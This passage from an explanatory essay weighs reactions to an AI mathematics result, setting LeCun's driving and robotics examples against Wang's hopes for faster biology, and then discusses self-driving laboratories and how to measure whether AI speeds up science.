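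The first response is a fair correction, but it doesn't fully answer LeCun. A teenager's 17 years of seeing and moving about included almost no driving, so the teenager learned to drive from far less driving data than the cars did. The second response is compatible with what LeCun wrote, since a car can be safer than a human driver on familiar roads and still be unable to drive everywhere. LeCun's examples count against the claim that AI now surpasses people at everything, but they don't cast doubt on the Riemann proof. They are also consistent with Hilton's forecast of an AI that is superb at mathematics and mediocre at much else.

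Alexandr Wang of Meta drew the opposite conclusion from the same proof. He expects AI to speed up biological research massively. He argued that when earlier models struggled outside mathematics, "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" (quoted in Hindustan Times), and he thinks they mainly lacked specialist knowledge. But if he is right, being better at mathematics wouldn't have given them that knowledge, and some of it may have to come from laboratories.

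LeCun's point about robots matters for science because someone or something has to do the experiments. But a laboratory is easier for a robot than a kitchen or a city street, because its owners can fix the position of every bottle and design the equipment around the robot. Jedlička describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system plans experiments and robots perform them. These laboratories can run through the night and start each experiment as soon as the last one ends. They don't make cells grow faster, so they should help most where experiments are short and people cause most of the delay.

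Scientists' use of AI is easier to measure than how much faster it makes them. Jedlička cites a Stanford University report that counted about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. A laboratory could add to that total by using AI to analyse old data, without completing any experiment sooner. A better test would be to give similar projects to laboratories with and without AI and record how long each takes to reach a result that another laboratory can reproduce.
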